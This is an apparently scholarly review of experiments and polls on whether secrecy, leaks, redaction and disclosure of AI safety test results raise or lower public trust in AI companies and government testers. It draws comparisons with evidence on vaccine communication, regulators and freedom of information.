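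### When secrecy makes information more convincing

Secrecy can also increase people's confidence in information. In *The Secrecy Heuristic*, Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) reported three experiments on US foreign policy in which people treated secrecy as a sign of quality. In one, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when making recommendations about foreign political candidates.

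In another experiment, participants read two real policy papers from 1995, one by the State Department and one by the National Security Council, about whether the United States should intervene to stop a sale of fighter jets between other countries. The government had already released both papers under the Freedom of Information Act. In their New York Times essay *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, the researchers explained that people rated identical information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret. People also thought national security decisions were wiser when the same information behind them was described as secret. The researchers wrote the essay after news broke that the National Security Agency was collecting Americans' phone and internet records. They worried that people would overestimate the value of secret intelligence when deciding how much privacy to give up for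 it.

This seems to contradict Nyhan and colleagues, but Travers and colleagues showed people the supposedly secret information, while the Flight 800 readers saw blacked-out text and assumed that someone was keeping information from them. Participants also answered different questions, and someone can think that a secret document is accurate and that officials were wrong to hide it.

Both reactions could occur with AI. If an official says that a model passed a classified test, some people may assume that the test was better than anything in a public report. They would trust the testers more without learning anything about whether the testers deserved it. Others may wonder what else the test found. The experiments don't show which reaction would be more common, because no participant received a verdict without the information behind it.

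Governments can also gain support by revealing a little of what they keep secret. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) uses two survey experiments to study unnamed officials' comments on secret foreign policy. These comments can raise support for the use of force, because people infer that the policy will succeed. An anonymous remark that a secret AI test went well might reassure people in the same way, and no named person would have to answer for it if it were false. Over time, though, officials who reveal only good results might give people a reason to suspect the next result they withhold, and an experiment on a single disclosure can't measure that.

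### Mishandled and leaked documents

In *Documents and democracy*, Maxey and Butler (2025) varied what they told participants about the type of document involved, whether the White House had handled top secret documents correctly, and whether the evidence of mishandling concerned civilian or military officials. The public generally tolerated secrecy and executive power, but mishandling reduced its confidence in democracy as a whole.

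Moynihan's commission had warned of such wider damage in 1997 without citing an experiment. Maxey and Butler's experiments provide some evidence for it, but the damage they found came from breaking secrecy rules, while the commission blamed secrecy itself. If an official took a classified AI evaluation home and lost it, people might think less of institutions that had nothing to do with AI. The experiments don't show that people would react the same way to an evaluation that officials had classified and stored properly.

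A recent Swiss experiment with 2,208 people, *The Damaging Effect of Leaks*, compared a leak with two legal ways of releasing the same information. Participants read an invented news item about a bill on air pollution limits. Depending on the version, the environment office had drafted the bill with scientists, environmental groups or industry associations. The versions also differed in whether the minister explained this cooperation at a press conference or a newspaper got internal documents about it, either under the freedom of information law or through a data leak.

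Participants then rated from 0 to 10 how trustworthy the minister and the drafting process seemed. According to the *Online Appendix for The Damaging Effect of Leaks*, the leak lowered trust in the minister by 0.69 points and trust in the process by 0.76, compared with the press conference. Both ratings were practically the same whether the minister volunteered the information at the press conference or it came out through a freedom of information request. In a thesis with two smaller experiments on city councils, Mackeviciute also found that voluntary disclosure brought the councils no additional benefit.

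Voters from the fictional minister's own party, the Centre Party, were an exception. They trusted the minister about 0.6 points less after a freedom of information request than after a press conference. Simple party loyalty would suggest the opposite, since loyal voters should be the first to excuse their own side.

The leak may have done damage for a reason unrelated to secrecy. The German version of the news item used the word *Datenleck*, which can also mean a breach of computer security, so some readers may have blamed the minister for careless data protection. The paper also concludes that leaks do more harm when the information is controversial, but the evidence for this is mixed. The leak lowered the drafting process's score by a further 0.34 points when industry associations rather than scientists had helped to write the bill, but this difference could be due to chance.

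Still, the main result fits Pozen's suggestion that people react more angrily when a secret comes out against an institution's will. Anthropic itself disclosed that its unreleased Model 2 existed, which may have reduced trust in the company less than a leak to a newspaper would have.

People's politics can also affect how they react to a leak. In *Leaking Trust*, Sparks and Hutchens varied whether the argument in a US Supreme Court leak was liberal or conservative, and found that ideology affected people's reactions more than transparency did. If someone leaked an AI test, people who already wanted stricter regulation might welcome the same pages that others dismissed.

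Another advantage leaks have over official statements is that people tend to believe them. *Hacking the discourse* reports an online experiment in which participants found leaked emails more credible than other political information from anonymous sources, and warns that this makes leaks a possible source of disinformation. A forged or selectively edited AI evaluation could be especially hard to correct, because the agency would have to publish the classified original to prove what was wrong with the leaked copy.

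### The limits of a single online session

The closest experiments involving AI concern a different kind of disclosure. *The transparency dilemma* reports thirteen experiments in which people such as professors, analysts and artists disclosed using AI in their work. Participants trusted them less than people who disclosed nothing. These results offer little guidance on safety testing, where the institution discloses a check on AI, not its own reliance on AI.

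An experiment on secret AI tests would need several groups. The first group could read the full results of an evaluation, the second a redacted version and the third only the verdict. The fourth would learn that the government had tested the model and classified the results, and the fifth would hear nothing about a test. Comparing the last two groups would show whether people become more suspicious when an agency acknowledges a secret test, which no existing experiment has shown.

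Even that experiment would measure only a first reaction. Nyhan and colleagues had participants read the documents and give their opinions in the same session. The effect might have vanished by the following week, or grown as people talked to friends who shared their doubts. Sunstein and Vermeule describe beliefs spreading from person to person over time, which can't happen in a single session with each participant alone at a computer.

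Few citizens will read a redacted AI report. Most will hear about it secondhand, as most Americans heard about the 28 missing pages of the inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001. Nyhan and colleagues expect news stories that dwell on redactions to provoke more suspicion than the documents themselves. But people often pay little attention to the news. In the Swiss experiment, only 66 per cent of participants could identify afterwards how the information had become public. They chose from three answers, so those who had forgotten would guess correctly a third of the time, and perhaps only half of the participants remembered. The leak may have had a larger effect on the people who noticed it, but in ordinary life many people wouldn't notice.

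Real news also comes with competing claims. A participant who reads one paragraph about a secret operation has no other information about it, whereas a voter may hear the president defend it and the opposition attack it on the same day.

Einstein and Glick (2015), in *Cynicism, Conspiracies, and Contemporaneous Conditions Moderating Experimental Treatment Effects*, warn that participants' knowledge of current events can change what an experiment measures. Both Flight 800 studies ran while Malaysia Airlines Flight 370 was in the news, the first during the search for the plane and the second a few weeks after investigators identified a piece of its wreckage. Thoughts of a missing plane may have made a cover-up seem more plausible. A study of secret AI tests could likewise get different results if it ran just after a model had helped someone commit a crime.

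Almost half of the participants in the first Flight 800 study were under 30, only 3 per cent were 60 or older, and 18 per cent were Republicans. Random assignment makes the comparison between the groups fair, but the results may not hold for older or more conservative people. Myrick's samples were closer to the American population.

The effect of habitual secrecy is the hardest to study. Each experiment changed one document or one story, while an AI agency may withhold dozens of results over several years. People might get used to this and stop noticing, or each refusal might make them more suspicious of the next. Researchers could follow the same participants through a series of redacted reports, but they can't randomly assign people to live under a more secretive government.

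## Experiments on whether disclosure raises trust

People who want AI companies and governments to publish more of their safety tests often argue that openness builds trust. It may, and it could also lead people to trust careful testers more and careless ones less. Disclosure could also slow the loss of trust after a failure, because people who already knew that tests can miss flaws may be less shocked when one does.

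A company that publishes a bad result may lose trust that day, but people's opinion of it will be more accurate, and they may forgive it more easily if the flaw later causes harm. Most of the experiments on openness measure only whether trust goes up.

### The right to ask for records

Most people never use their right to see government records, but they might still like having it. *Latent transparency and trust in government* (Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin, 2020) tested whether knowing about this right makes people trust the government more. Earlier experiments on transparency had produced mixed results, and the researchers thought the contents of the documents might be the reason, since people might value being able to look even if they disliked what they found.

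In two survey experiments, researchers told some American adults about the Freedom of Information Act or about the data the government publishes for anyone to use. Contrary to their expectations, people who had read about the Act trusted government agencies no more than a control group did, or slightly less. One guess is that reading about the right to request records reminded people how much agencies don't volunteer. An AI testing agency that offers its results on request shouldn't expect the offer to improve its reputation. The right to request results could still be worth having, since a journalist who uses it may find out whether the agency does good work.

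*Transparency and trust*, an account of three earlier experiments, treats openness like hygiene, as something that doesn't raise trust but can lower it when it disappoints. Diners similarly rarely praise a restaurant for its clean kitchen but leave if they see a dirty one.

The wider research is a little more favourable. *Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022) combined 49 studies containing 436 estimates of how transparency affects trust in government. The average effect was positive but small (0.13), and was weaker when governments opened up their decision-making or released information by computer.

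Even that average may overstate how much openness raises trust. In a thesis at Bocconi University, Ripamonti reviewed the research and found that observational studies often link transparency with higher trust, while experiments give more ambiguous results. In many observational studies, the same people rate both how open the government is and how much they trust it, so someone who likes the government may answer both questions favourably, whatever it publishes.

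### Regulators that publish their decisions

Government AI testers perhaps most closely resemble the agencies that inspect schools, hospitals and banks. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues (2019) ran an experiment on three such agencies with 1,546 Dutch adults. Each participant read a short description of one agency, which supervised financial markets, education or health care. A control group read nothing more. The others read that the agency had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and finally punished it. Some also learned how the agency had reached its decision, why, or both.

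People who read about the decision trusted the education and health inspectorates more than the control group did. For the financial regulator, the difference was too small to rule out chance. The researchers suggest that finance may be too abstract and technical for information about a single decision to make people feel closer to the agency. If so, AI testing could have the same problem.

Giving reasons raised trust further only for the education inspectorate. That agency had fined a school, and participants agreed with its punishment less than with those of the other two agencies and thought the decision was harder. Reasons may therefore help most when people doubt a decision, as they might if an agency approved the release of an AI model that had done alarmingly well on a weapons test.

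But the experiment can't separate the effect of openness from the effect of good news. The control group didn't know that the agency had punished anyone, and participants generally approved more of punishment than of a second chance. Trust may have risen because the agency had been tough, and might have fallen if it had let the offender go. The researchers would also have needed to test a case in which the agency was lenient.

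Regulators also publish information about the companies they oversee, as a government body would if it released an AI company's test results. *Regulators as guardians of trust?* (2024) tested 12 versions of such information, covering consumer rights, healthcare safety and nuclear plant safety, on 5,303 people in the Netherlands. Overall, publication slightly raised trust in the industries concerned, though the effect varied by industry and version. It did not generally damage trust, which should reassure officials who fear that publishing safety information will only frighten people.

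### Bad news about a vaccine

During the COVID-19 pandemic, health authorities had to decide whether to mention a vaccine's drawbacks, knowing that some people might then refuse it. In *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021) tested different descriptions of a hypothetical vaccine on more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Some participants read vague reassurance, for example that its side effects were "acceptable". Others read specific information, either favourable or unfavourable, such as that it was less effective than a flu vaccine.

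Disclosing unfavourable facts made people less willing to take the vaccine but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance lowered their trust, made them more likely to endorse conspiracy theories and didn't make them more willing to take the vaccine. Nyhan and colleagues had found a similar rise in conspiracy belief when they put black boxes on documents, but here evasive wording produced the rise even though no text was visibly missing.

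Acceptance and trust can move in different directions because they are judgements about different things. Someone who reads that a vaccine works less well than she had hoped has a reason to want it less, but she also has a reason to believe what the authority says next, because she has learned that it will tell her bad news. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen describes the hesitancy that follows open communication as based on reasons, so officials can still address it. Vague communication makes people feel that someone may be misleading them, and more reassurance is a poor response to that feeling.

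The same split could follow an unfavourable AI test. If a government agency reported that a model gave untrained people real help with a chemical weapon, fewer people might want it released, but more might believe the agency when it called another model safe. A company that published the same result about its own model would be in a weaker position than a health authority because it also built the product, so readers might admire its honesty but think less of its engineers.

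An AI tester also has less excuse than a health authority for softening bad news. When people refuse a good vaccine, more of them fall ill, but people who object to the release of a dangerous model may be right.

A British experiment used more realistic messages. According to The Communication Initiative, researchers gave 2,928 adults one of three texts about COVID-19 vaccination. The persuasive text, based on the National Health Service's website, encouraged vaccination and simply called the vaccines safe and effective. The balanced text gave figures for their benefits and side effects, admitted uncertainties and corrected likely misunderstandings. The third text fell in between. Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports that people found the balanced text no less trustworthy than the persuasive one. People with neutral or negative views of the vaccine, whom officials most need to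 reach, found it slightly more trustworthy.

*The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic* reports a survey of 763 vaccine-hesitant people, of whom 265 said that communication from scientists and politicians had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265, about 91 per cent blamed communication they couldn't understand and about 61 per cent felt that key information was missing. This is weaker evidence than an experiment, since people don't always know why they hold an opinion, and some who already disliked vaccines may have blamed official communication for that dislike.

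### Admitting doubt

Officials can also be too ready to admit doubt. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which had stated clearly that there was no link between vaccines and autism, began to emphasise that a link could not be ruled out. The University of Copenhagen (2026) describes an experiment in which nearly 3,000 Americans read the old statement, the new one or neither. The new statement made people think vaccines were riskier and made them less willing to get vaccinated. According to LISAvienna, the researchers concluded that it created unwarranted doubt and undermined trust in health authorities.

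This result doesn't contradict that of Petersen and colleagues, because their participants read definite facts about a drawback, while the CDC's new text expressed a doubt that the research didn't support. An AI tester could make the CDC's mistake by announcing that it "can't rule out" a danger after many good tests had failed to find one. Robert Böhm, who led the study, advises officials to explain how any uncertainty fits into the research as a whole and to give a clear recommendation.

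In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns summarise earlier reviews, which found that people react worst to uncertainty when it comes from disagreement among experts and often don't mind it when it comes from limited data. The reviews also found that people respond better to a numerical range than to a verbal warning.

Expert disagreement may be among the most useful things to publish about an AI evaluation, but readers who learn how sharply Anthropic's chemistry experts disagreed about Fable 5.1 may trust the evaluation less than if they had seen only its conclusion. That higher trust would depend on not knowing about a real disagreement.

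### How much detail to give

Some experiments vary how much an institution discloses about its use of AI, rather than about safety tests. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people to read short news articles that an AI tool had edited or largely written. They excluded from the analysis six people who had missed or skipped a notice about the AI, even though the instructions told everyone to read it.

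The other 34 first read four articles without notices. About half then read eight articles with a one-line notice saying that AI had helped. The rest read eight with a longer notice, which described the AI's tasks, said a human editor had reviewed the article, and gave an address for reporting errors.

| | No notice | One line | Detailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the news outlet, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
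| Trust in lifestyle articles, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Willing to subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |
| Source checks per article | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.46 |

Detailed notices lowered trust in lifestyle articles but not political ones, and fewer people wanted to subscribe after reading them. Yet 22 of the 34 participants preferred the detailed version. The sample was small, so these results are only suggestive. Because everyone read the articles without notices first, tiredness or familiarity with the invented outlet could explain some of the changes.

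The researchers had planned to treat source checks as a sign of distrust, but participants more often said they had checked because a topic interested them. Distrust that leads people to check sources can also be healthy. A reader who looks up the source of an article, or the evidence behind an AI company's safety claim, will have a better reason for their opinion.

*The transparency dilemma*, by Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, reports thirteen experiments in which people were trusted less after admitting that they had used AI. Lucau, George-Voicu and Christensen (2026) write in *Uneven Use, Similar Trust?* that Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to lower perceived legitimacy, meaning that people thought AI was not a proper way to do the work. Publishing a safety test should not raise that objection, since few people think it improper to test a product. Lucau and colleagues also mention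 an advertising study in which disclosure had both positive and negative effects.

The question of how to serve readers who want different amounts of detail also applies to safety testing. In Prajod and colleagues' experiment, eight of the 11 people who preferred the one-line notice suggested a short notice that readers could expand, known as detail on demand. An AI company could put the result, the threshold and the name of the tester on one page, with links to the methods and the experts' disagreements. Nobody in the experiment tried an expandable notice, so its effect on trust is unknown. A short page could also mislead people who never open the links, if it sounds reassuring and the bad news appears only in the linked material.

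### Audits, labels and certificates

Some researchers want an independent body to read AI evaluations on the public's behalf and publish a verdict. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) presents outside audits as an answer to public suspicion that companies exaggerate their safety. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification, backed by evidence that the public can inspect.

It is hard to find experiments that show people an AI audit result or a safety certificate and then measure their trust. In interviews about AI labels for *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), people most often favored a label from an unbiased third party and had mixed views on letting companies certify themselves. Interviews can show which label people say they want, but not whether they would believe it or notice it on a real product.

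Another kind of label tells social media users that AI made an image. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) found that people's trust in these labels was fragile if some were wrong. Users can sometimes spot a mislabelled photograph, but they would struggle to spot a wrong safety certificate before the model did harm. People might therefore trust a wrong certificate for longer than they should.

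### Making trust fit performance

Average trust doesn't show whether people trust the right institutions. Suppose one agency finds 9 out of 10 serious flaws in AI models and another finds 4, but the public knows neither figure and rates its trust in each agency at 6 out of 10. An auditor then publishes the figures, and trust rises to 7 for the first agency and falls to 3 for the second. Average trust has dropped from 6 to 5, so a researcher who measured only the average would conclude that disclosure had failed, even though people now know which agency to believe. If the agencies had instead issued promotional brochures and trust in each had risen to 8, the same researcher would have concluded that the brochures worked.

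Researchers can detect this difference only if they vary the quality of the work as well as the institution's openness, which most of the government experiments don't do. Petersen and colleagues came closer by giving people either good or bad facts about the vaccine, and acceptance fell when the facts were bad, as it should. Participants' trust in the authorities rose with candour, but the experiment didn't show whether people could tell a competent authority from an incompetent one.

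*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposes manipulative tactics in an AI model's advice. After a debriefing, the 238 people who had used it gave the advice lower accuracy ratings than the 250 who hadn't (3.15 against 3.93) and intended to rely on it less (2.81 against 3.63). These lower ratings are an improvement if the advice was manipulative, but an interface that made people suspicious of all AI advice could produce the same results. A better test is whether the interface also lowers trust in honest advice.

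The debriefing lowered ratings in both groups, but less among people who had used the interface. Their rating of the advice's accuracy fell by 0.61 points, compared with 0.98 in the other group. The drop was smaller because they had already lowered their trust before the debriefing.

### After something goes wrong

Stedtnitz and colleagues tested whether an early admission of uncertainty softens the effect of later bad news. In December 2020 they asked 2,165 people in Britain to imagine a new COVID-19 vaccine. Some saw a single estimate of its effectiveness or of its risk of serious side effects. Others saw the same estimate with a range around it, and some of those also read why the manufacturer couldn't be more exact. Later in the survey, everyone in these groups read an update in which the real figure was at the bad end of the range. For side effects, the figure rose from 2 cases in 10,000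 to 6.

At first, seeing a range didn't make people less willing to have the vaccine, although the version with an explanation slightly lowered perceived safety, by 0.16 on a seven-point scale. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to have the vaccine than people who had seen only the estimate. The result for side effects was similar but could be due to chance. The range did little to protect people's opinion of how safe or effective the vaccine was, and Stedtnitz and colleagues didn't measure whether it protected trust in the manufacturer.

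An AI company could likewise say that its filters probably miss between 1 and 6 dangerous requests in 100, instead of announcing that they miss 2. If outsiders later found that the filters missed 6, the company would have given fair warning. But if they missed 20, the range would make the company look worse, because it would have been wrong about its own uncertainty too.

*Breaking bad news without breaking trust* (Grimmelikhuijsen, de Vries and Zijlstra, 2018) examined how a Dutch regulator's announcement of its own real error affected public trust. The researchers measured trust five days before the regulator issued a press release about the error, then ran an experiment two days after its release. The press release, which apologised and focused on improvements, didn't reduce trust. Newspaper articles, which concentrated on what had gone wrong, made people think the regulator was less competent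 but no less honest or well-meaning. The researchers think announcing the error before journalists could report it may have helped.

Aleksovska, Salomonsen and colleagues (2025), in *Damage control*, showed 1,568 Danes media allegations that a regulator of food safety, data protection or finance had been too lenient or too strict. The regulator either stayed silent or replied with an excuse, a justification, an apology or a promise to fix the problem. Replying generally worked better than silence. Justifications and promises to fix the problem seemed the most effective, though this varied by regulator and type of failure. The researchers had expected replies that accepted responsibility to work best.

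If a government agency's classified test misses a dangerous ability in an AI model, the agency may be unable to justify the miss or promise to fix the problem publicly. If it can reply, a justification may win back trust whether or not the agency deserves it. A promise could do the same, but outsiders can later check whether the agency kept it if the agency publishes enough about the new tests.

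## Surveys of trust in AI companies and government testers

Polls measure the opinions people already hold, whereas experiments measure their reactions to a text a researcher has just given them. In polls, most Americans distrust AI companies, and they don't trust the government that tests those companies' models much more. A single poll can't show whether secrecy caused this distrust.

### Demand for test results

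Verasight, an American polling company, surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89 per cent supported making AI companies "publicly disclose the results of safety testing" for their most powerful systems. Another question, on independent review of those systems before release, also drew 89 per cent support. The parties hardly differed. According to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 90 per cent of Democrats and 88 per cent of Republicans supported disclosure. (That article gives the survey dates as 18–29 June, but the questionnaire and a later summary, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), give 18–19 June.)

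The 89 per cent for disclosure is less informative than it looks. Respondents could only support or oppose the idea, with no option for people who had never thought about it. Verasight mentioned no drawbacks and didn't explain what "results" covered. Someone might want to see a model's score on a virology test without wanting the company to publish the virus design the model produced. In the same survey, 87 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would help people develop biological or chemical weapons. At least three-quarters must have both supported disclosure and had this concern, but Verasight didn't ask what they would want if the two conflicted.

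Other pollsters have mentioned a different drawback, slower progress. Vigers and Lall, in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, report that 80 per cent of adults in a survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US think tank, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. The consumer group Public Citizen dates the survey to September 2025. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 86 per cent supported making companies meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Disclosure might stay just as popular if pollsters mentioned its risks, but helping an attacker is a much more serious drawback than waiting longer for a new model.

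### Government, companies or independent experts

Verasight also asked, "who do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe?" Thirty per cent chose the US government, 14 per cent chose Anthropic, and 56 per cent said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. Verasight's headline was that Americans trust the government twice as much, but this is true only of the 44 per cent who chose one of the two.

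Verasight ran the survey during a public dispute between the government and Anthropic over the safety of a new model, so some respondents may have been taking sides. Republicans preferred the government by 38 per cent to 9 per cent. The question was also about the government as a whole, not CAISI, which many respondents had probably never heard of. The answers are therefore weak evidence of trust in the people who run the tests.

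The polling firm YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for Anthropic between 1 November and 11 December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Only 15 per cent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. Twenty per cent trusted the federal government, and 43 per cent trusted independent experts.

Anthropic has an interest in these answers because it sells AI models and is campaigning for compulsory independent testing, which it promoted in the same announcement. The 15 per cent figure reflects badly on its own industry, so the company had little commercial reason to exaggerate it, but distrust of AI companies helps its case for outside testers. The large sample reduces the margin of error to 0.6 points but can't correct for differences in how people understood the question.

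The Gallup survey asked more directly about testing and let people choose more than one tester. In August 2026, Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) asked 1,000 adults to choose who should monitor AI safety. Just Capital, a non-profit that studies business conduct, used a non-random online sample, so its figures are less reliable.

| Survey | Question | Experts | Government | Companies |
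|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Who should test AI before release? | 72% | 48% | 37% |
| Anthropic | Whom do you trust to decide on AI? | 43% | 20% | 15% |
| Verasight | Whom do you trust more to judge the model? | Not offered | 30% | 14% |
| Just Capital | Who should monitor AI safety? | 13% | 23% | 18% |

The wording of the options may explain why Just Capital's result is an apparent exception. The experts on its list were an "international board of industry experts", and the government option was a new agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration. People may think that industry experts are not independent, and they may prefer a hypothetical new agency to the existing government.

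The word "independent" also makes the experts in the other two surveys look better, because respondents can picture anyone they like. METR's reviewers are outside experts, but Anthropic could have vetoed their report, and no pollster has asked whether people would still call them independent. Trust might also depend on politics. A University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey of 2,519 US adults in October 2025 found that AI itself wasn't a polarised issue, but that Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind.

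*Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026), a paper for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI's conference, reports a survey of 2,000 US adults on what kind of body they would trust to manage the most powerful AI systems. Respondents could choose the American government, another country's government, a company, a partnership between government and business, a partnership of several countries, or no oversight at all. People preferred the two partnerships, although they had earlier rated American dominance in AI as very important. CAISI's agreements with companies are arguably already a partnership between government and business. However, none of the choices specified a partnership that keeps its results secret, so the survey doesn't show whether people would trust one.

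### Suspicion of motives

Many Americans doubt what AI companies say about safety. When Verasight asked about the regulations AI companies had proposed for their industry, 43 per cent thought the proposals were designed mainly to benefit the companies, for example by blocking competition. Nine per cent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, 15 per cent saw both motives equally, and 33 per cent weren't sure. In a CBS News survey of 2,064 adults a month earlier, large majorities thought that companies encouraged people to use AI partly to gain more power (*Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

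Companies lobby openly for rules that suit them, so thinking that they do isn't a conspiracy belief, and a person can think so without believing that anyone is hiding a dangerous test result. But someone who thinks a company's safety proposals are self-serving will probably doubt that it blacked out a passage to protect the public.

### Trust in other countries

In March and April 2025 the polling company Ipsos asked 23,216 adults in 30 countries whether they trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an average of 54 per cent said they did. The figure was highest in Singapore, at 81 per cent, and lowest in the United States, at 31 per cent. In Britain it was 39 per cent.

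Openness doesn't seem to explain this ranking. Americans have had a legal right to request government records since 1966, yet they were the least trusting. But openness could still make a difference, because countries differ in many other ways and people in some of them may hesitate to criticise their government in a survey.

In another survey that spring, the Pew Research Center found that 44 per cent of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively, 13 points more than in the Ipsos survey. Perhaps people find it easier to call a government effective than responsible, or perhaps the two samples differed. A gap of ten points between polls with different questions may not reflect a real change in opinion.

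### Before and after June 2026

Americans distrusted the institutions that manage AI years before the government had a body for testing advanced models. *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reported a survey of 2,000 people, which found only low to moderate trust in governments, companies and other institutions to develop and manage AI in the public interest. University researchers were among the most trusted, but only 50 per cent of respondents had confidence in them. The secret tests of 2025 and 2026 can't have caused that distrust, though they may have added to it.

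Researchers would ideally measure the effect of learning about the tests by questioning the same people before and after. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closest. The centre interviewed 1,241 people in February or March 2026 and again in June or July. In between, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. The share of Americans who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI was 65 per cent in the first survey and 68 per cent in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent over the same period, so the surveys could detect a change of opinion.

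Still, the centre did not ask about secrecy or trust in testers. Someone could have stopped trusting CAISI without changing their view of regulation, especially if they already wanted more of it.

Quinnipiac's figures on a broader question also changed little between March and September 2026. The share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 per cent in April 2025 to 55 per cent in March 2026, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), and was 53 per cent in September. The large rise came before the summer's news about government testing. But people may expect harm from AI because they fear for their jobs, so their opinion of the testers may have changed differently.

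### Three explanations for one correlation

A poll might find that people who distrust government AI testers are also more likely to think the testers are secretive. The secrecy may have caused the distrust, or people who already disliked the government may have assumed it was hiding something. Party loyalty may also have produced both opinions, without either affecting the other.

Party loyalty alone could create a strong correlation between distrusting the testers and thinking they are secretive. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 voters, half support the president. Among supporters, 20 per cent distrust the testers and 20 per cent think they are secretive. Among opponents, both figures are 80 per cent. Within each group the two opinions are unrelated, so a supporter who distrusts the testers is no more likely than any other supporter to call them secretive.

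| | Distrust the testers | Of these, call them secretive | Trust the testers | Of these, call them secretive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| Opponents | 400 | 320 | 100 | 80 |
| Everyone | 500 | 340 (68%) | 500 | 160 (32%) |

In this example, publishing more would not increase trust, because opponents would still distrust the president's testers. A pollster who looked only at the bottom row might advise the testers to publish more anyway, because distrustful people are more than twice as likely to complain about secrecy.

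American opinion on AI partly fits this pattern. Democrats and Republicans mostly agree on general principles, such as compulsory disclosure, but differ more about the current government's performance. In the Annenberg survey that began in June 2026, 80 per cent of Democrats and 58 per cent of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 67 per cent of adults disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI. Some of those who disapproved might distrust a government test even if they could read the full report.

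AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that less than half of US adults trusted information from government agencies, and that trust had declined since 2024 across a range of major issues. The presidency changed parties during that time, so part of the decline may have come from Democrats who had trusted the same agencies under President Biden.

In a small experiment within its survey, Verasight told half the respondents that "a Senator" had proposed making AI companies transfer 50 per cent of their stock to a public fund, and the other half that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Republican support was 59 per cent without his name and 48 per cent with it. A pollster could run the same kind of experiment about a secret AI test, telling half the respondents that "the government" had classified the results and the other half that the Trump administration had.

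### A Canadian study of false beliefs

Lavigne, Bélanger and colleagues (2022), in *Hide and seek*, studied the link between false beliefs and perceived secrecy during the COVID-19 pandemic. They surveyed about 1,000 Canadians each time in April 2020, June 2020 and January 2021, and 600 people answered both of the last two surveys. In January, participants rated from 0 to 10 how likely six false statements were to be true. Three resembled conspiracy theories, such as the claim that China had created the virus to increase its power. The other three were false health claims, such as the claim that hydroxychloroquine was an effective treatment.

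People with more false beliefs saw the government as less transparent, even after the researchers accounted for party, ideology, trust in scientists and news habits. On a scale from 0 to 10 for how likely it was that governments were hiding information, someone certain that all six statements were true scored about 6.5 points higher than someone certain that all six were false. The link was weaker for the milder complaint that the provincial government was not transparent about what drove its decisions. Between June and January, people with false beliefs were also more likely to start or continue thinking that governments were hiding information.

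The link may exist partly because agreeing with some of the statements already implied suspicion. Another statement was that the government was exaggerating the virus's risks to restrict people's rights, and anyone who believed that already thought the government was being dishonest. Lavigne and colleagues checked for this and found that believing some statements without an obvious conspiracy also predicted suspicion.

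A bigger problem is that the researchers asked about the false beliefs only in January 2021, so they couldn't tell whether people had already held them in June. Someone who decided in the autumn that the government was hiding something might have looked for other sources and learned the false claims there. Lavigne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't completely rule out this reverse effect, or some other cause of both, and suggest that suspicion and false beliefs may reinforce each other.

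They have one more piece of evidence for the causal direction they prefer. Participants who thought governments were hiding information described it in their own words, and those who believed the false statements were far more likely to describe a plot to manipulate the public. This shows how people justify their suspicion, but not necessarily what caused it, because someone who already distrusted the government could have adopted the plot later as a reason.

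Even if the study is right about false beliefs, it doesn't show that secrecy is harmless, because it measured how open people thought their governments were, not how open they actually were. Canadians who were sure of a plot might have stayed suspicious after a full release of documents, but others might have changed their minds.

A study of AI testing would need to measure both trust in CAISI and belief that it is hiding results in every round. If people who thought in March that CAISI was hiding results had lost more trust by July than others who had trusted it equally in March, the belief in secrecy would more likely be causing the distrust. If people who distrusted CAISI in March had become more convinced by July that it was hiding results, the distrust would more likely be causing the belief. Both could happen at once, and news during those months could still affect some groups more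 than others.

### Conspiracy beliefs about AI

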